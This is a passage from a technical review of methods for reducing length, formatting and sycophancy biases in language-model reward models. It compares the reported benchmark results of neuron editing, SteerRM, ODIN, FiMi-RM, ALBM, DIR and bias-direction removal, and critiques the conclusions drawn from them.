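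Shinoda and colleagues also split the RewardBench pairs by the other four features. The penalty and regression target only length, while neuron editing targets all five features. The table gives accuracy before correction and the change in points after it.

| Pairs | FsfairX | Penalty | Regression | Neuron editing | GRM | Penalty | Regression | Neuron editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
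| Overlap, aligned | 79.48 | +7.2 | +8.1 | 0.0 | 92.20 | +0.6 | −1.2 | −0.6 |
| Overlap, conflicting | 82.49 | +3.5 | +3.9 | +0.8 | 89.88 | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| Exclamation marks, aligned | 90.78 | +0.7 | +0.7 | +0.7 | 94.33 | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| Exclamation marks, conflicting | 71.13 | +6.2 | +7.2 | +1.0 | 85.57 | +2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Bold text, aligned | 94.00 | −2.0 | −2.0 | 0.0 | 94.00 | −2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
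| Paragraph breaks, aligned | 93.24 | – | – | +0.5 | 92.79 | – | – | +0.9 |
| Paragraph breaks, conflicting | 75.63 | – | – | −0.7 | 90.68 | – | – | −1.1 |

The table omits the paragraph results for the penalty and regression because the published percentages cannot come from the same set of pairs as the others. It also omits the results on the conflicting pairs for bold text. Every reward model scored either 66.67% or 100% on them, which suggests there were as few as three pairs.

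On FsfairX, the two length corrections improved accuracy on both kinds of overlap pair and on pairs with conflicting exclamation marks. In many of these pairs, the wrong answer is probably also longer. Neuron editing had smaller effects, even though it targeted these features directly. It made both reward models slightly worse on conflicting paragraph pairs. Shinoda and colleagues tentatively attribute this to interactions between the edits for different biases.

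### Whether neuron editing avoids the tradeoff

Shinoda and colleagues conclude that neuron editing reduces reliance on spurious features without a tradeoff. For FsfairX, the evidence is weak because the method hardly changed the model. It edited 1,900 of 2.2 million neurons, or 0.085%. Accuracy rose by 0.09 points on pairs where the shorter answer is better and by 0.11 points on the others, or one more correct pair in each group. On RM-Bench, Hard accuracy fell by 0.8 points and Easy accuracy rose by 0.5, so if anything the model relied slightly more on style.

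The choice of settings also favoured this outcome. Shinoda and colleagues tuned the number of neurons on items from RewardBench, then tested on separate RewardBench items from the same sources. They did not tune the penalty or the regression, for which they used settings from earlier work. The small RewardBench gain for FsfairX did not carry over to RM-Bench, which they had not used for tuning.

The GRM results are better. Neuron editing changed 1.7% of this model's neurons, raised Hard accuracy by 1.9 points and lowered Easy accuracy by 0.5. The length penalty gained more on Hard (5.6 points) and lost more on Easy (2.7), so neuron editing lost less Easy accuracy for each point it gained on Hard. But Shinoda and colleagues tested the penalty at only one strength, and a weaker penalty might also gain two points on Hard while losing little on Easy.

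Shinoda and colleagues also had each reward model pick the best and worst of five answers that language models generated for each of 60,000 prompts, and counted how often the best was longer than the worst. For FsfairX, this happened 63.2% of the time before correction and 63.4% after neuron editing. For GRM, it happened 54.9% of the time before correction, 51.7% after neuron editing and 25.7% after the penalty. The last figure shows a strong preference for short answers, which was barely visible in GRM's RewardBench scores. It is hard to justify, though the right figure is unknown because longer answers may be better more or less than half the time.

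### SteerRM

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, also edit activations, but they use a sparse autoencoder to decide what to remove. This is a separate network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers train such networks in the hope that each feature will have a recognizable meaning, which single neurons often lack. The method has three steps:

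1. GPT-4.1 mini wrote 500 answers with Markdown formatting and a plain-text copy of each with the same words.
2. Sun and colleagues measured how much more active each feature was on the Markdown version. They ranked features by the average difference relative to how much it varied between pairs, and kept the top ten across the model's first ten layers.
3. When the reward model scores an answer, the method sets these ten features to zero, converts the result back into ordinary activations and passes it on to the next layer.

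Most of the highest-ranked features were in layers 1 to 3, and one responds to the asterisks that mark bold text. Shinoda and colleagues also found most of their bias-related neurons in early layers. Both results suggest that reward models detect formatting in their early layers, where it may be easier to separate from content.

The RM-Bench results for six reward models based on Llama 3.1 are below. Each cell gives accuracy before and after the correction.

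| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 88.9 → 83.9 | 74.9 → 74.1 | 47.3 → 56.5 | 70.3 → 71.5 |
| QRM | 87.8 → 81.1 | 73.4 → 71.2 | 47.5 → 54.9 | 69.5 → 69.1 |
| URM | 83.9 → 78.3 | 73.7 → 73.0 | 53.7 → 61.0 | 70.5 → 70.8 |
| Llama base | 85.5 → 81.3 | 73.3 → 71.8 | 51.0 → 54.4 | 69.9 → 69.2 |
| Llama instruct | 90.7 → 87.1 | 75.8 → 75.1 | 43.8 → 50.1 | 70.1 → 70.8 |
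| Tulu | 91.9 → 86.4 | 73.8 → 73.6 | 33.9 → 44.2 | 66.5 → 68.1 |

On average, Hard accuracy rose by 7.3 points and Easy accuracy fell by 5.1. Sun and colleagues attribute the Easy loss to the removal of a formatting shortcut that had inflated the original scores. Normal accuracy, which they describe as stable, fell in all six models, by one point on average. Some of that loss may come from the autoencoder, which reconstructs activations imperfectly and so changes the reward even when no feature is removed.

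Sun and colleagues also tried debiasing without an autoencoder. They averaged the difference in activations between the Markdown and plain-text versions, then subtracted this average from the activations of every answer. Skywork's accuracy fell to 20.8% on Easy and 54.0% on Normal, and rose to 81.5% on Hard. They conclude that effective debiasing requires an autoencoder. The comparison is too weak to support that, because subtracting the same vector from both plain and formatted answers does not remove the difference between them. A fairer baseline would remove the vector's whole direction from the activations, as Fein and colleagues do.

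The right features also depend on the reward model. When Sun and colleagues corrected Tulu using the ten features they had selected for Skywork, its Easy accuracy fell from 91.9% to 54.2% and its Hard accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3%. Hard again exceeded Easy, and the total fell by 6.5 points. All the models share the Llama architecture and encode formatting in similar features, but evidently use those features differently.

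Skywork's gain on Hard also depended on the number of example pairs. It was 1.4 points with 100 pairs, 9.2 with 500, and 6.8 with 1,000. Selecting features from RM-Bench's own answers gave the largest gain, 13.2 points, but this used material from the test.

SteerRM had similar results on a reward model based on Gemma 2, gaining 5.7 points on Hard and losing 4.3 on Easy. Sun and colleagues also tested politeness on 200 mathematics and coding items. Adding phrases such as "glad to help" to the wrong answers lowered Skywork's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and removing politeness features raised it to 66.0%. They did not add polite phrases to the correct answers, so the experiment could not measure any loss of accuracy on pairs where politeness favors the correct answer.

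### What the exchanges would mean on preference data

RM-Bench has as many Easy comparisons as Hard ones, but in preference data the longer answer wins about 58% of the time. The table shows the RM-Bench results weighted by each mix, without the Normal comparisons. The last row is for *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026), which retrained a 9-billion-parameter reward model on reweighted training pairs and compared the results with SteerRM's.

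| Correction | Change on Easy | Change on Hard | Overall, equal mix | Overall, 58% aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length penalty, FsfairX | −6.0 | +9.7 | +1.8 | +0.6 |
| Regression, FsfairX | −28.8 | +30.3 | +0.7 | −4.0 |
| Neuron editing, FsfairX | +0.5 | −0.8 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Length penalty, GRM | −2.7 | +5.6 | +1.4 | +0.8 |
| Regression, GRM | −17.2 | +21.3 | +2.1 | −1.0 |
| Neuron editing, GRM | −0.5 | +1.9 | +0.7 | +0.5 |
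| SteerRM, average of six models | −5.1 | +7.3 | +1.1 | +0.1 |
| Retraining on reweighted pairs | −14.0 | +14.2 | +0.1 | −2.2 |

With an equal mix, every correction except neuron editing on FsfairX raises accuracy at least slightly, and regression on GRM gives the largest gain in the table. With 58% aligned pairs, both regressions and the retraining method lower accuracy, and SteerRM's gain almost disappears.

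Results on real preference data would probably be less favourable than the last column suggests, because length is a more useful tiebreaker there than on RM-Bench. The smaller corrections still give a net gain under both mixes, which suggests that a developer can remove some style bias while losing little or no accuracy. The largest corrections, which remove or reverse most of the bias, would lose accuracy on data like the training set.

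## Training a reward model to ignore length or style

A developer who controls a reward model's training can build debiasing into the training loss. Researchers have tested some of these methods by measuring accuracy on held-out pairs from the same preference data. The results vary widely, even for a single method. ODIN, an early design, lowered held-out accuracy by 4.3 points in one study and raised it by 1.4 in another.

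### From product of experts to two heads

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose Lips Sink Ships*, brought product of experts from NLI to reward models. With Bradley-Terry probabilities, the product becomes a sum of scores, so training minimizes

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\Delta r_q + \Delta r_\ell\big),$$

where $\Delta r_q$ is the main model's score for the chosen answer minus its score for the rejected one, and $\Delta r_\ell$ is the same difference for an expert that captures length.

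Suppose the main model scores the chosen answer 0.5 higher than the rejected one, and the length expert scores the longer answer 0.85 higher, which corresponds to a 70% chance of being chosen. Ordinary training would push the main model's score difference upwards with a strength of $1-\sigma(0.5) = 0.38$. With the length expert, the push falls to 0.21 if the chosen answer is longer and rises to 0.59 if it is shorter. The main model therefore learns most from pairs in which the shorter answer was chosen, just as BERT learns most from examples where word overlap suggests the wrong label when training discounts word overlap.

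ODIN (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) puts two output layers, or heads, on one language model, one to score quality and one to score length. The loss penalizes any correlation between the quality score and the answer's length, and encourages the length score to correlate with length. Developers discard the length head after training.

Later papers mostly use the two methods as baselines. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, trained a reward model with product of experts and tested it on RM-Bench. The method changed the reward model only slightly. Total accuracy rose from 68.10% to 68.99%, while Hard accuracy rose by 2.2 points and Easy accuracy fell by 0.4.

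### FiMi-RM's fitted length curve

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, argue that a straight line describes length bias poorly. Their method, FiMi-RM, first learns the shape of the bias and then removes it:

1. **Warm-up.** Train a reward model in the ordinary way, so that it acquires the usual length bias.
2. **Fitting.** Leave the reward model unchanged and train a tiny network, with about 6,400 parameters, to predict its scores from answer length alone. The training maximizes the correlation between the predicted scores $\hat r$ and the actual scores $r$.
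3. **Debiasing.** Train the reward model on the usual preference loss plus a penalty, $L = L_{\text{BT}} + |\rho(r, \hat r)|$, where $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation over a batch. Every eight steps, switch between training the reward model and refitting the tiny network.

The fitted curve rises almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattens and in some cases falls slightly. A fixed penalty per character would therefore subtract too much from the longest answers.

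Zhao and colleagues trained reward models on 30,000 pairs from Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, and tested them on about 5,000 held-out pairs from the same source, in which the longer answer won 58% of the time. They compared FiMi-RM with ordinary training, ODIN and a length penalty applied to the finished model.

### Accuracy on held-out preferences

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, using WebGPT, a set of human judgements between answers to questions. They tested ODIN, which balances the training data by length, and their own method, ALBM. They report failure rates on a "length-sensitive" and a "length-neutral" subset, which they formed by comparing the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers. The ordinary reward model fails on 64% of the length-neutral pairs, far more than the 50% expected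 by chance, so these appear to be the pairs in which the shorter answer won, and the length-sensitive pairs those in which the longer one did. The table converts the failure rates to accuracies.

| Data and base model | Method | All pairs | Longer answer preferred | Shorter answer preferred | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 70.14 | 80.72 | 56.88 | 1.04 |
| | Length penalty | 70.45 | 79.76 | 59.01 | 1.06 |
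| | ODIN | 70.08 | 78.61 | 59.50 | 1.03 |
| | FiMi-RM | 69.75 | 73.60 | 65.70 | 1.04 |
| Anthropic, Gemma2-9B | Ordinary | 66.42 | 80.86 | 47.63 | 0.81 |
| | Length penalty | 67.31 | 79.41 | 51.81 | 0.87 |
| | ODIN | 67.81 | 76.81 | 56.69 | 0.90 |
| | FiMi-RM | 67.34 | 69.07 | 66.38 | 0.92 |
| WebGPT, Vicuna-7B | Ordinary | 62.23 | 80.55 | 35.84 | 0.50 |
| | Balanced data | 59.06 | 55.69 | 62.79 | 0.47 |
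| | ODIN | 57.92 | 54.92 | 60.95 | 0.40 |
| | ALBM | 63.18 | 69.51 | 53.45 | 0.60 |

Every method lost accuracy on the first group of pairs, where the longer answer was preferred, and gained accuracy on the second. On Qwen, FiMi-RM gained 1.24 points on the second group for each point it lost on the first. It needed 1.38 to break even, so overall accuracy fell by 0.39 points. On Gemma, it gained 1.59 points for each point lost, and overall accuracy rose by 0.92 points.

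Neither overall change is clearly different from zero. The drop on Qwen is about 20 of the 5,000 pairs. FiMi-RM changed the outcome on at least 390 pairs. If each change had been equally likely to help or hurt, a net difference of 20 would be typical. The gain on Gemma is about 1.7 times the typical chance difference. The shifts within the two groups are far too large to be due to chance.

Milder debiasing gained more accuracy for each point it lost. With both base models, the length penalty gained more than two points where the shorter answer won for each point it lost where the longer one did, and it slightly raised overall accuracy. Going from ODIN to FiMi-RM on Gemma gained another 9.7 points where the shorter answer won but lost 7.7 where the longer one did, and overall accuracy fell by half a point. An ordinary reward model may thus rely on length more than is useful even for predicting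 its own annotators' choices. If so, overall accuracy falls only when debiasing removes more than this excess.

The ordinary Gemma model was right on only 47.63% of the pairs in which the preferred answer was the shorter one, so length outweighed content in its scores too often.

### Whether FiMi-RM lost only the shortcut

Zhao and colleagues argue that accuracy is lower on pairs with a longer preferred answer because the model no longer uses length as a shortcut, not because it has lost ability. Ranking answers by length alone would score 100% on those pairs. Because they are the majority, the bias also raises a biased model's overall accuracy.

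The last column of the table, which gives $d'$ as in the earlier table for the two halves of HANS, supports this. Here $d' = z(A_+) + z(A_-)$, where $A_+$ and $A_-$ are the accuracies on pairs with a longer and a shorter preferred answer. A fixed bonus for the longer answer raises the first term and lowers the second by about the same amount, so $d'$ reflects how well the reward model separates good answers from bad ones apart from that bonus. FiMi-RM left $d'$ unchanged on Qwen and raised it on Gemma. Its losses on pairs with a longer preferred answer are about what we would expect if the reward model had stopped favouring long answers and otherwise stayed the same.

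On Qwen, Zhao and colleagues saw the Bradley-Terry loss rise from 0.530 to 0.566 during the debiasing stage. They attribute this rise, too, to the discarded shortcut, but its size gives some reason for doubt. A predictor that uses only which answer is longer, and is right 58% of the time, has a loss of 0.680, compared with 0.693 for guessing. If length and content were independent given the label, losing this information could raise the loss by at most 0.013, about a third of the observed rise. The size of the length difference may hold more information than its direction alone, which could explain some of the remainder. But FiMi-RM may also have become less sensitive to detail, which longer answers tend to have more of.

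FiMi-RM also had less training. All the models ran for 938 steps, but FiMi-RM used 240 of them to fit the length curve and about half of the last 218 to refit it. That left about 590 updates for the reward model itself, which was therefore trained on fewer preference pairs. Having fewer updates could alone account for the 0.39-point dip on Qwen, and it makes the gain on Gemma more impressive.

The length penalty doesn't change training, so comparing it with ODIN gives a rough test of whether ODIN loses training signal. On Qwen, the penalty and ODIN improved accuracy by similar amounts (2.1 and 2.6 points) on pairs where the preferred answer was shorter, but ODIN's overall accuracy was 0.37 points lower. That difference is in the expected direction but amounts to only about 18 pairs. A better test would compare FiMi-RM with a stronger length penalty, tuned to match its accuracy on pairs where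 the preferred answer is shorter.

These results do not settle whether a developer should want a reward model whose scores don't correlate with length. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people often prefer detailed answers and some prompts ask for them. They judge the debiasing a success partly because language models tuned with FiMi-RM did better on several benchmarks. Those gains are evidence that the debiasing is useful, but they don't measure how well the reward model agrees with the annotators.

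### Adjusting the influence of length to the prompt

Bu and colleagues make a stronger objection. They argue that a method that suppresses length equally for every prompt will do worse on prompts that need long answers, such as a request for a simple explanation of a difficult subject.

Their method, ALBM, has a quality head and a length head like ODIN's, but keeps both. A third head reads only the prompt and decides how much the length score should count:

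$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + p(x)\,\ell(x,y).$$

The training loss penalizes correlation between $q$ and length, as in ODIN, and also pushes the weights of the first two heads to be orthogonal. Scoring an answer takes 0.75% longer than with an ordinary reward model.

ODIN and balanced data overcorrected for length on WebGPT. Both were more accurate when the shorter answer was the better one, and their scores had slight negative correlations with length (−0.07 and −0.11, compared with 0.51 for ordinary training). Overall accuracy fell by 4.3 points with ODIN and 3.2 points with balanced data. ALBM removed almost all of the correlation and raised overall accuracy by about one point. Its $d'$ also rose, from 0.50 to 0.60, while ODIN's fell to 0.40, which suggests that ODIN also lost some ability to judge content.

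The comparison does not directly show that ALBM recognizes which prompts call for long answers. Bu and colleagues label a pair length-sensitive by comparing the lengths of its two answers, without separately judging the prompt. A reward model with a moderate, uniform length bias would also score between an ordinarily trained model and ODIN on the two subsets.

In a second, more direct experiment, Bu and colleagues took questions from four online forums, including ones about academia, baking and legal advice. They measured accuracy after lengthening the preferred answer and shortening the rejected one, and again after doing the reverse. The difference between the two accuracies measures how much a reward model depends on length. For ALBM, this difference varied between forums roughly in line with how strongly human ratings correlated with length. The ordinary reward model depended heavily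 on length in every forum, and ODIN depended on it less. With only four forums, the agreement could partly be luck, but it is what one would expect if the third head worked as intended.

ODIN's results on Anthropic's data also complicate the case against uniform suppression. There it kept a clear preference for longer answers and lost almost no accuracy on Qwen, and it had the highest overall accuracy of the four methods on Gemma. How strongly a method suppresses length may therefore matter as much as whether it adapts to the prompt. Bu and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that some combinations of model and data produce little length bias.

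### DIR's mutual-information penalty

A Pearson correlation detects straight-line relationships. Li and colleagues replaced it with mutual information, which measures dependence of any form between two quantities. They also applied the penalty to the reward model's last hidden layer instead of its score. If that layer contains no information about which answer is longer, the score computed from it cannot contain any either.

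Mutual information is hard to calculate exactly, so their method, DIR, estimates an upper bound on it. For each pair $i$ in a batch of $B$, let $b_i$ record whether the chosen answer is longer, and let $\Delta h_i$ be the difference between the hidden layers for the two answers. A small classifier $q$ learns to predict $b_i$ from $\Delta h_i$, and the reward model learns to make that prediction impossible by minimizing

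$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i}\Big[\log q(b_i \mid \Delta h_i) - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j}\log q(b_j \mid \Delta h_i)\Big]$$

alongside the preference loss. The second term scores the same prediction against every label in the batch. Suppose the longer answer won half of the pairs and the classifier always gives the correct label a probability of 0.9. The penalty is then $\tfrac12(\log 0.9 - \log 0.1) \approx 1.10$. If the classifier can do no better than 0.5, the penalty is zero. A strength setting, $\lambda$, controls how much the penalty counts.

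DIR tries to erase the shortcut from the model's representations, whereas the NLI losses left word overlap easier to extract from them. Erasing information about length may also erase information about useful detail.

Li and colleagues trained on 80,000 pairs from the Skywork preference data, starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their RM-Bench results were as follows:

| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | Total |
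|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.24 | 72.30 | 42.76 | 68.10 |
| Product of experts | 88.86 | 73.17 | 44.94 | 68.99 |
| ALBM | 90.32 | 71.50 | 47.88 | 67.40 |
| DIR, $\lambda = 1$ | 88.93 | 73.59 | 47.88 | 69.35 |
| DIR, $\lambda = 10$ | 74.85 | 71.29 | 64.41 | 70.18 |

The Hard scores for ALBM and for DIR at $\lambda = 1$ are identical, and neither is consistent with the total in its row. RM-Bench's total is the average of the other three columns, so the published totals imply Hard accuracy of about 40.4% for ALBM and 45.5% for DIR. Li and colleagues also report scores by domain, which match the published totals much better than the published Hard scores do. If the totals are right, ALBM did worse than ordinary training on RM-Bench, despite its good results on WebGPT.

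At $\lambda = 1$, DIR raised total accuracy by 1.25 points and Normal accuracy, where style gives no help, by 1.3 points, while Easy accuracy fell by only 0.3. But the correlation between reward and length fell only from 0.533 to 0.468, so much of the length bias probably remained. When Li and colleagues trained on a different dataset, HelpSteer3, with some artificial flattery added, the length penalty again raised Hard accuracy by more than four points and lowered Easy accuracy by about one point or less.

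At $\lambda = 10$, Hard accuracy was 21.7 points higher than with ordinary training, and Easy accuracy was 14.4 points lower. The total is the highest in the table, but the reward model was no better at recognizing correct answers. Normal accuracy fell by a point, and $d'$ calculated from the Easy and Hard scores fell from 1.06 to 1.04. The rise in the total again depends on RM-Bench's equal mix of Easy and Hard comparisons. Without the Normal comparisons, the gain is 3.6 points with that mix and 0.7 points if 58% of the comparisons are Easy, as in Anthropic's data.

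The stronger setting gives different results on the two benchmarks. When Li and colleagues varied $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 10, accuracy on RewardBench peaked at 1 and dropped substantially at 10. They call this overcorrection, but on RM-Bench the model at $\lambda = 10$ still did better when the correct answer had the richer style, so it had not begun to favour short, plain answers. Huang and colleagues showed that a preference for short answers also raises scores on RewardBench, so weaker length bias should have helped there. The drop therefore looks more like a real loss of ability than the result of discarding a shortcut, as Zhao and colleagues describe.

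### DIR on flattery and formatting

Li and colleagues tested DIR on two other biases by planting them in the training data. To plant sycophancy, the tendency to favour answers that agree with the user, they added "Yes, you are right." to the start of one answer in some HelpSteer3 pairs. In the hardest setting, 80% of pairs had the phrase, and it was in the chosen answer 70% of the time. They tested each reward model on ordinary pairs and on pairs with the phrase added to the rejected answer.

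In that setting, ordinary training scored 86.4% on ordinary pairs and 79.7% on pairs with a flattering wrong answer. DIR scored 87.2% and 86.2%, nearly closing the gap without losing accuracy on the ordinary pairs. But Li and colleagues did not test pairs with the phrase in the better answer, where a debiased model would probably lose accuracy.

Some of DIR's improvement must come from something other than removing a shortcut. In three of the nine settings, the phrase was equally likely to appear in the chosen and the rejected answer, so there was no shortcut to remove. DIR still raised overall accuracy in those settings by 2.6 to 3.1 points. The penalty may act as a general regularizer, much as learning from a teacher did in NLI.

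The formatting experiment used 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback, plus a small number (about 2%) in which bold text or a list was falsely labelled as better than the same content without it. A reward model trained on this data in the ordinary way preferred the bold version 89.0% of the time and the list version 92.5% of the time. DIR reduced these figures to 51.2% and 52.0%. On RewardBench, DIR scored 5.3 points lower than ordinary training on the section where ordinary training did best, and between 6.5 and 8.7 points higher on the other three.

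The control condition makes these gains hard to interpret. Leaving out the false pairs also removed the formatting bias, but it lowered accuracy on all four sections by 3.7 to 7.6 points. Removing 2% of the data, all of it mislabelled, should not lower accuracy that much. Li and colleagues conclude that filtering harms what the model learns about quality. Variation between training runs is at least as plausible an explanation, and it could affect DIR's scores by similar amounts.

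### Rewarding relevance to the prompt

Some newer methods try to strengthen the features that should matter instead of suppressing particular shortcuts. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2026) describes asking a language model which attributes should determine quality and using its answers to guide training. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) proposes splitting a reward model's representation into factors that are sufficient to predict the reward and factors, such as length, that should not affect it.

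Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, use relevance to the prompt as the feature to strengthen. They trained a decoder to reconstruct a representation of the prompt from an answer alone, using 20,000 prompts with four answers each. The answers to one prompt differ in length and tone but share its subject, so the decoder should learn to rely on the subject. Its error $s$ is low when an answer closely reflects the prompt. The reward model then trains on

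$$L = -\log\sigma\big((r_c - r_r) + k\,(s_c - s_r)\big),$$

where $c$ and $r$ mark the chosen and rejected answers and $k$ sets the strength.

This is the same formula as product of experts, with $k\,s$ as the frozen partner's score. Here the partner gives the less relevant answer a higher score, so the reward model has to learn the opposite preference. Lu and colleagues show that the best reward under this loss is the ordinary reward minus $k\,s$, which lowers the scores of answers that have little to do with the prompt.

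On RewardBench, the method raised the accuracy of a 9-billion-parameter reward model from 83.22% to 86.83%:

| Training, Gemma-2-9B | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.37 | 63.37 | 89.73 | 82.88 | 83.22 |
| RRM | 97.21 | 67.98 | 80.95 | 91.40 | 85.93 |
| Causal decomposition | 94.69 | 68.86 | 88.24 | 89.87 | 86.83 |

RRM, an earlier method, adds artificial training pairs to weaken the link between surface features and preference. Lu and colleagues had to adapt RRM to their training setup, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

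The Reasoning section, which contains nearly half of the benchmark's pairs, accounts for about 3.4 points of the 3.6-point gain. Scores on Chat and Safety fell slightly. If the four sections count equally, the gain is 2.3 points. With a 2-billion-parameter model, accuracy over all pairs rose from 72.46% to 74.54%, but RRM reached 75.51%. The published scores are for the best-performing value of $k$, a setting that ordinary training does not have, so tuning may account for part of the gain.

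Lu and colleagues also tested length bias directly by writing a longer and a shorter version of the same answer. The ordinary 9-billion-parameter model favoured one length in about 75% of comparisons, while the debiased model split them almost evenly. Debiasing also raised accuracy from 50.0% to 64.2% when the model had to choose between an on-topic answer and one of similar length that drifts off topic. These tests support the claim that the method reduces length bias, but they use rewritten benchmark answers, so they do not measure whether the reward model still agrees with annotators on data like its training set.

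The reason the method works is less clear. The decoder gave the original answer a better score than a padded or flattering rewrite 87.7% of the time, but on real preference pairs it gave the chosen answer the better score only 48.7% of the time. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that relevance adds information that the preference labels lack. But their explanation of the method assumes that chosen answers usually fit the prompt better than rejected ones, and the training data showed only a small difference in that direction.

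Relevance is the wrong thing to reward for harmful requests, because a refusal reflects the prompt less closely than a compliant answer. Lu and colleagues therefore switched off the relevance term for about 7% of training pairs, where the chosen answer seemed much less relevant than the rejected one. Safety accuracy still fell by 1.5 points in the larger model and 4.2 in the smaller one. Lu and colleagues also warn that the method may favour answers that are on topic but factually wrong.

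## Whether reward-model debiasing helps with biases it did not target

Liu, Zheng and colleagues ran the same eleven tests on every debiased NLI model, whichever shortcut the debiasing had targeted. Studies of reward models usually measure little beyond the targeted bias and accuracy on a general benchmark. Two studies cover several biases each. Fein and colleagues removed biases from already trained reward models, and Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, fine-tuned reward models to reduce them. Neither study reports how correcting one bias affected the others.

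### Removing a bias direction

Fein and colleagues assume that a simple bias corresponds to a single direction in the reward model's last hidden layer. To find the direction for length, they run the reward model on long and short correct answers to the same questions and record the layer's output $h$ at the last token. The direction $p$ is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length one:

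$$p = \frac{\bar h_{\text{long}} - \bar h_{\text{short}}}{\lVert \bar h_{\text{long}} - \bar h_{\text{short}} \rVert}, \qquad h' = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p.$$

The second formula subtracts the part of $h$ that lies along $p$, and removes it completely at $\alpha = 1$, the value used in nearly all of their experiments. To remove several biases at once, they first make the directions perpendicular to avoid subtracting any shared part twice.

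If the reward is a weighted sum of the layer's values, $r = w \cdot h$, the formula also gives the effect on other biases. Let $q$ be the direction for a second bias. Removing $p$ changes the reward's dependence on $q$ from $w \cdot q$ to

$$w \cdot q - (w \cdot p)(p \cdot q).$$

The second bias stays the same only if the two directions are perpendicular or the reward did not depend on $p$. Suppose long answers tend to hedge, with $p \cdot q = 0.3$, and the reward model penalizes hedging, with $w \cdot q = -1$. If the model also rewards length ($w \cdot p = 1$), removing length strengthens the hedging penalty to −1.3. If it penalizes length ($w \cdot p = -1$), removing length weakens the hedging penalty to −0.7. Removing one bias can therefore strengthen or weaken another, so the effect has to be measured.

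### The padding test

The test of short and padded correct solutions mentioned earlier uses GSM8K, a dataset of school mathematics problems. Llama-3.1-8B attempted each problem 100 times, and Fein and colleagues kept one correct solution and one slightly longer incorrect solution (184 words on average). The same model then padded the correct solution. An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often, whether or not the correct one is padded.

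The five reward models tested were an older DeBERTa-based model from OpenAssistant, one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and three from Skywork's second generation. The table gives the percentage of problems on which each model ranked the correct solution first, before and after removing the length direction.

| Reward model | Short correct solution | Padded correct solution | Padded minus short |
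|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 → 45.8 | 83.7 → 46.6 | +34.2 → +0.8 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2 → 81.9 | 56.2 → 75.5 | −25.0 → −6.4 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2 → 75.3 | 67.7 → 69.8 | −7.5 → −5.5 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9 → 84.5 | 71.0 → 81.4 | −13.9 → −3.1 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3 → 78.9 | 67.5 → 75.9 | −11.8 → −3.0 |

DeBERTa could not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length. Its 83.7% accuracy on padded solutions therefore came from length alone, and removal lowered it to roughly chance. The four newer models had the opposite bias. Removal closed most of the gap for three of them but did not significantly help Skywork's Llama model.

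Some of the penalty on padding may be justified, because an 8-billion-parameter model wrote the padded versions and could have introduced mistakes or made the reasoning harder to follow. The test also includes no padded incorrect solutions, where penalizing length would help.

### Overcorrection in newer reward models

Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to training data that developers curated to remove the preference for long answers. This is plausible, but they did not compare reward models trained with and without the curation. The reversal also depends on the test. On RewardBench 2, all four newer models gave longer answers higher rewards, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. Removing the length direction left these correlations about the same or raised them slightly, but lowered DeBERTa's from 0.61 to 0.07.

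Correlations across a whole benchmark mix different prompts, and long answers may be better on some of them. To avoid this mixing, Fein and colleagues ran a second experiment in which a small Llama model wrote 64 answers to each of 512 general prompts from AlpacaEval. They then measured the correlation between reward and length within each set of 64. For this test they built a new length direction from AlpacaEval answers and also tried the regression method of Huang and colleagues.

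| Reward model | No correction | Direction removed | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.005 | +0.048 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.011 | −0.099 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | +0.134 | +0.087 | −0.065 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | +0.065 | +0.032 | −0.138 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | +0.088 | +0.041 | −0.228 |

The three Skywork models penalized padding in mathematics but mildly favoured longer answers here. They are therefore "overcorrected" only for some prompts, and a single adjustment for length would make one of these tendencies worse.

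Regression overcorrected all three Skywork models. When answers to all prompts were pooled, it lowered the average size of the correlation from 0.316 to 0.037, as intended, but within prompts the average size rose from 0.103 to 0.116. This supports the explanation suggested earlier for regression's reversal of FsfairX on RM-Bench, that regression treats differences between prompts as an effect of length. On GSM8K it erred in the opposite direction, leaving all five reward models favouring longer solutions to the same problem.

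The choice of correction modestly affected which answers the reward models selected. When each model picked the best of 64 GSM8K solutions, removing the direction raised DeBERTa's accuracy from 32.8% to 36.4% and changed the other models' accuracy by at most 0.2 points. Regression lowered the AllenAI model's accuracy from 71.5% to 67.9%.

### Hedging, stated confidence and answer position

Fein and colleagues measured bias against uncertainty by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before answers to questions from four datasets. Hedging the correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by 22.6 points on average. After they removed the hedging direction, the penalty was between −3.6 and 1.8 points.

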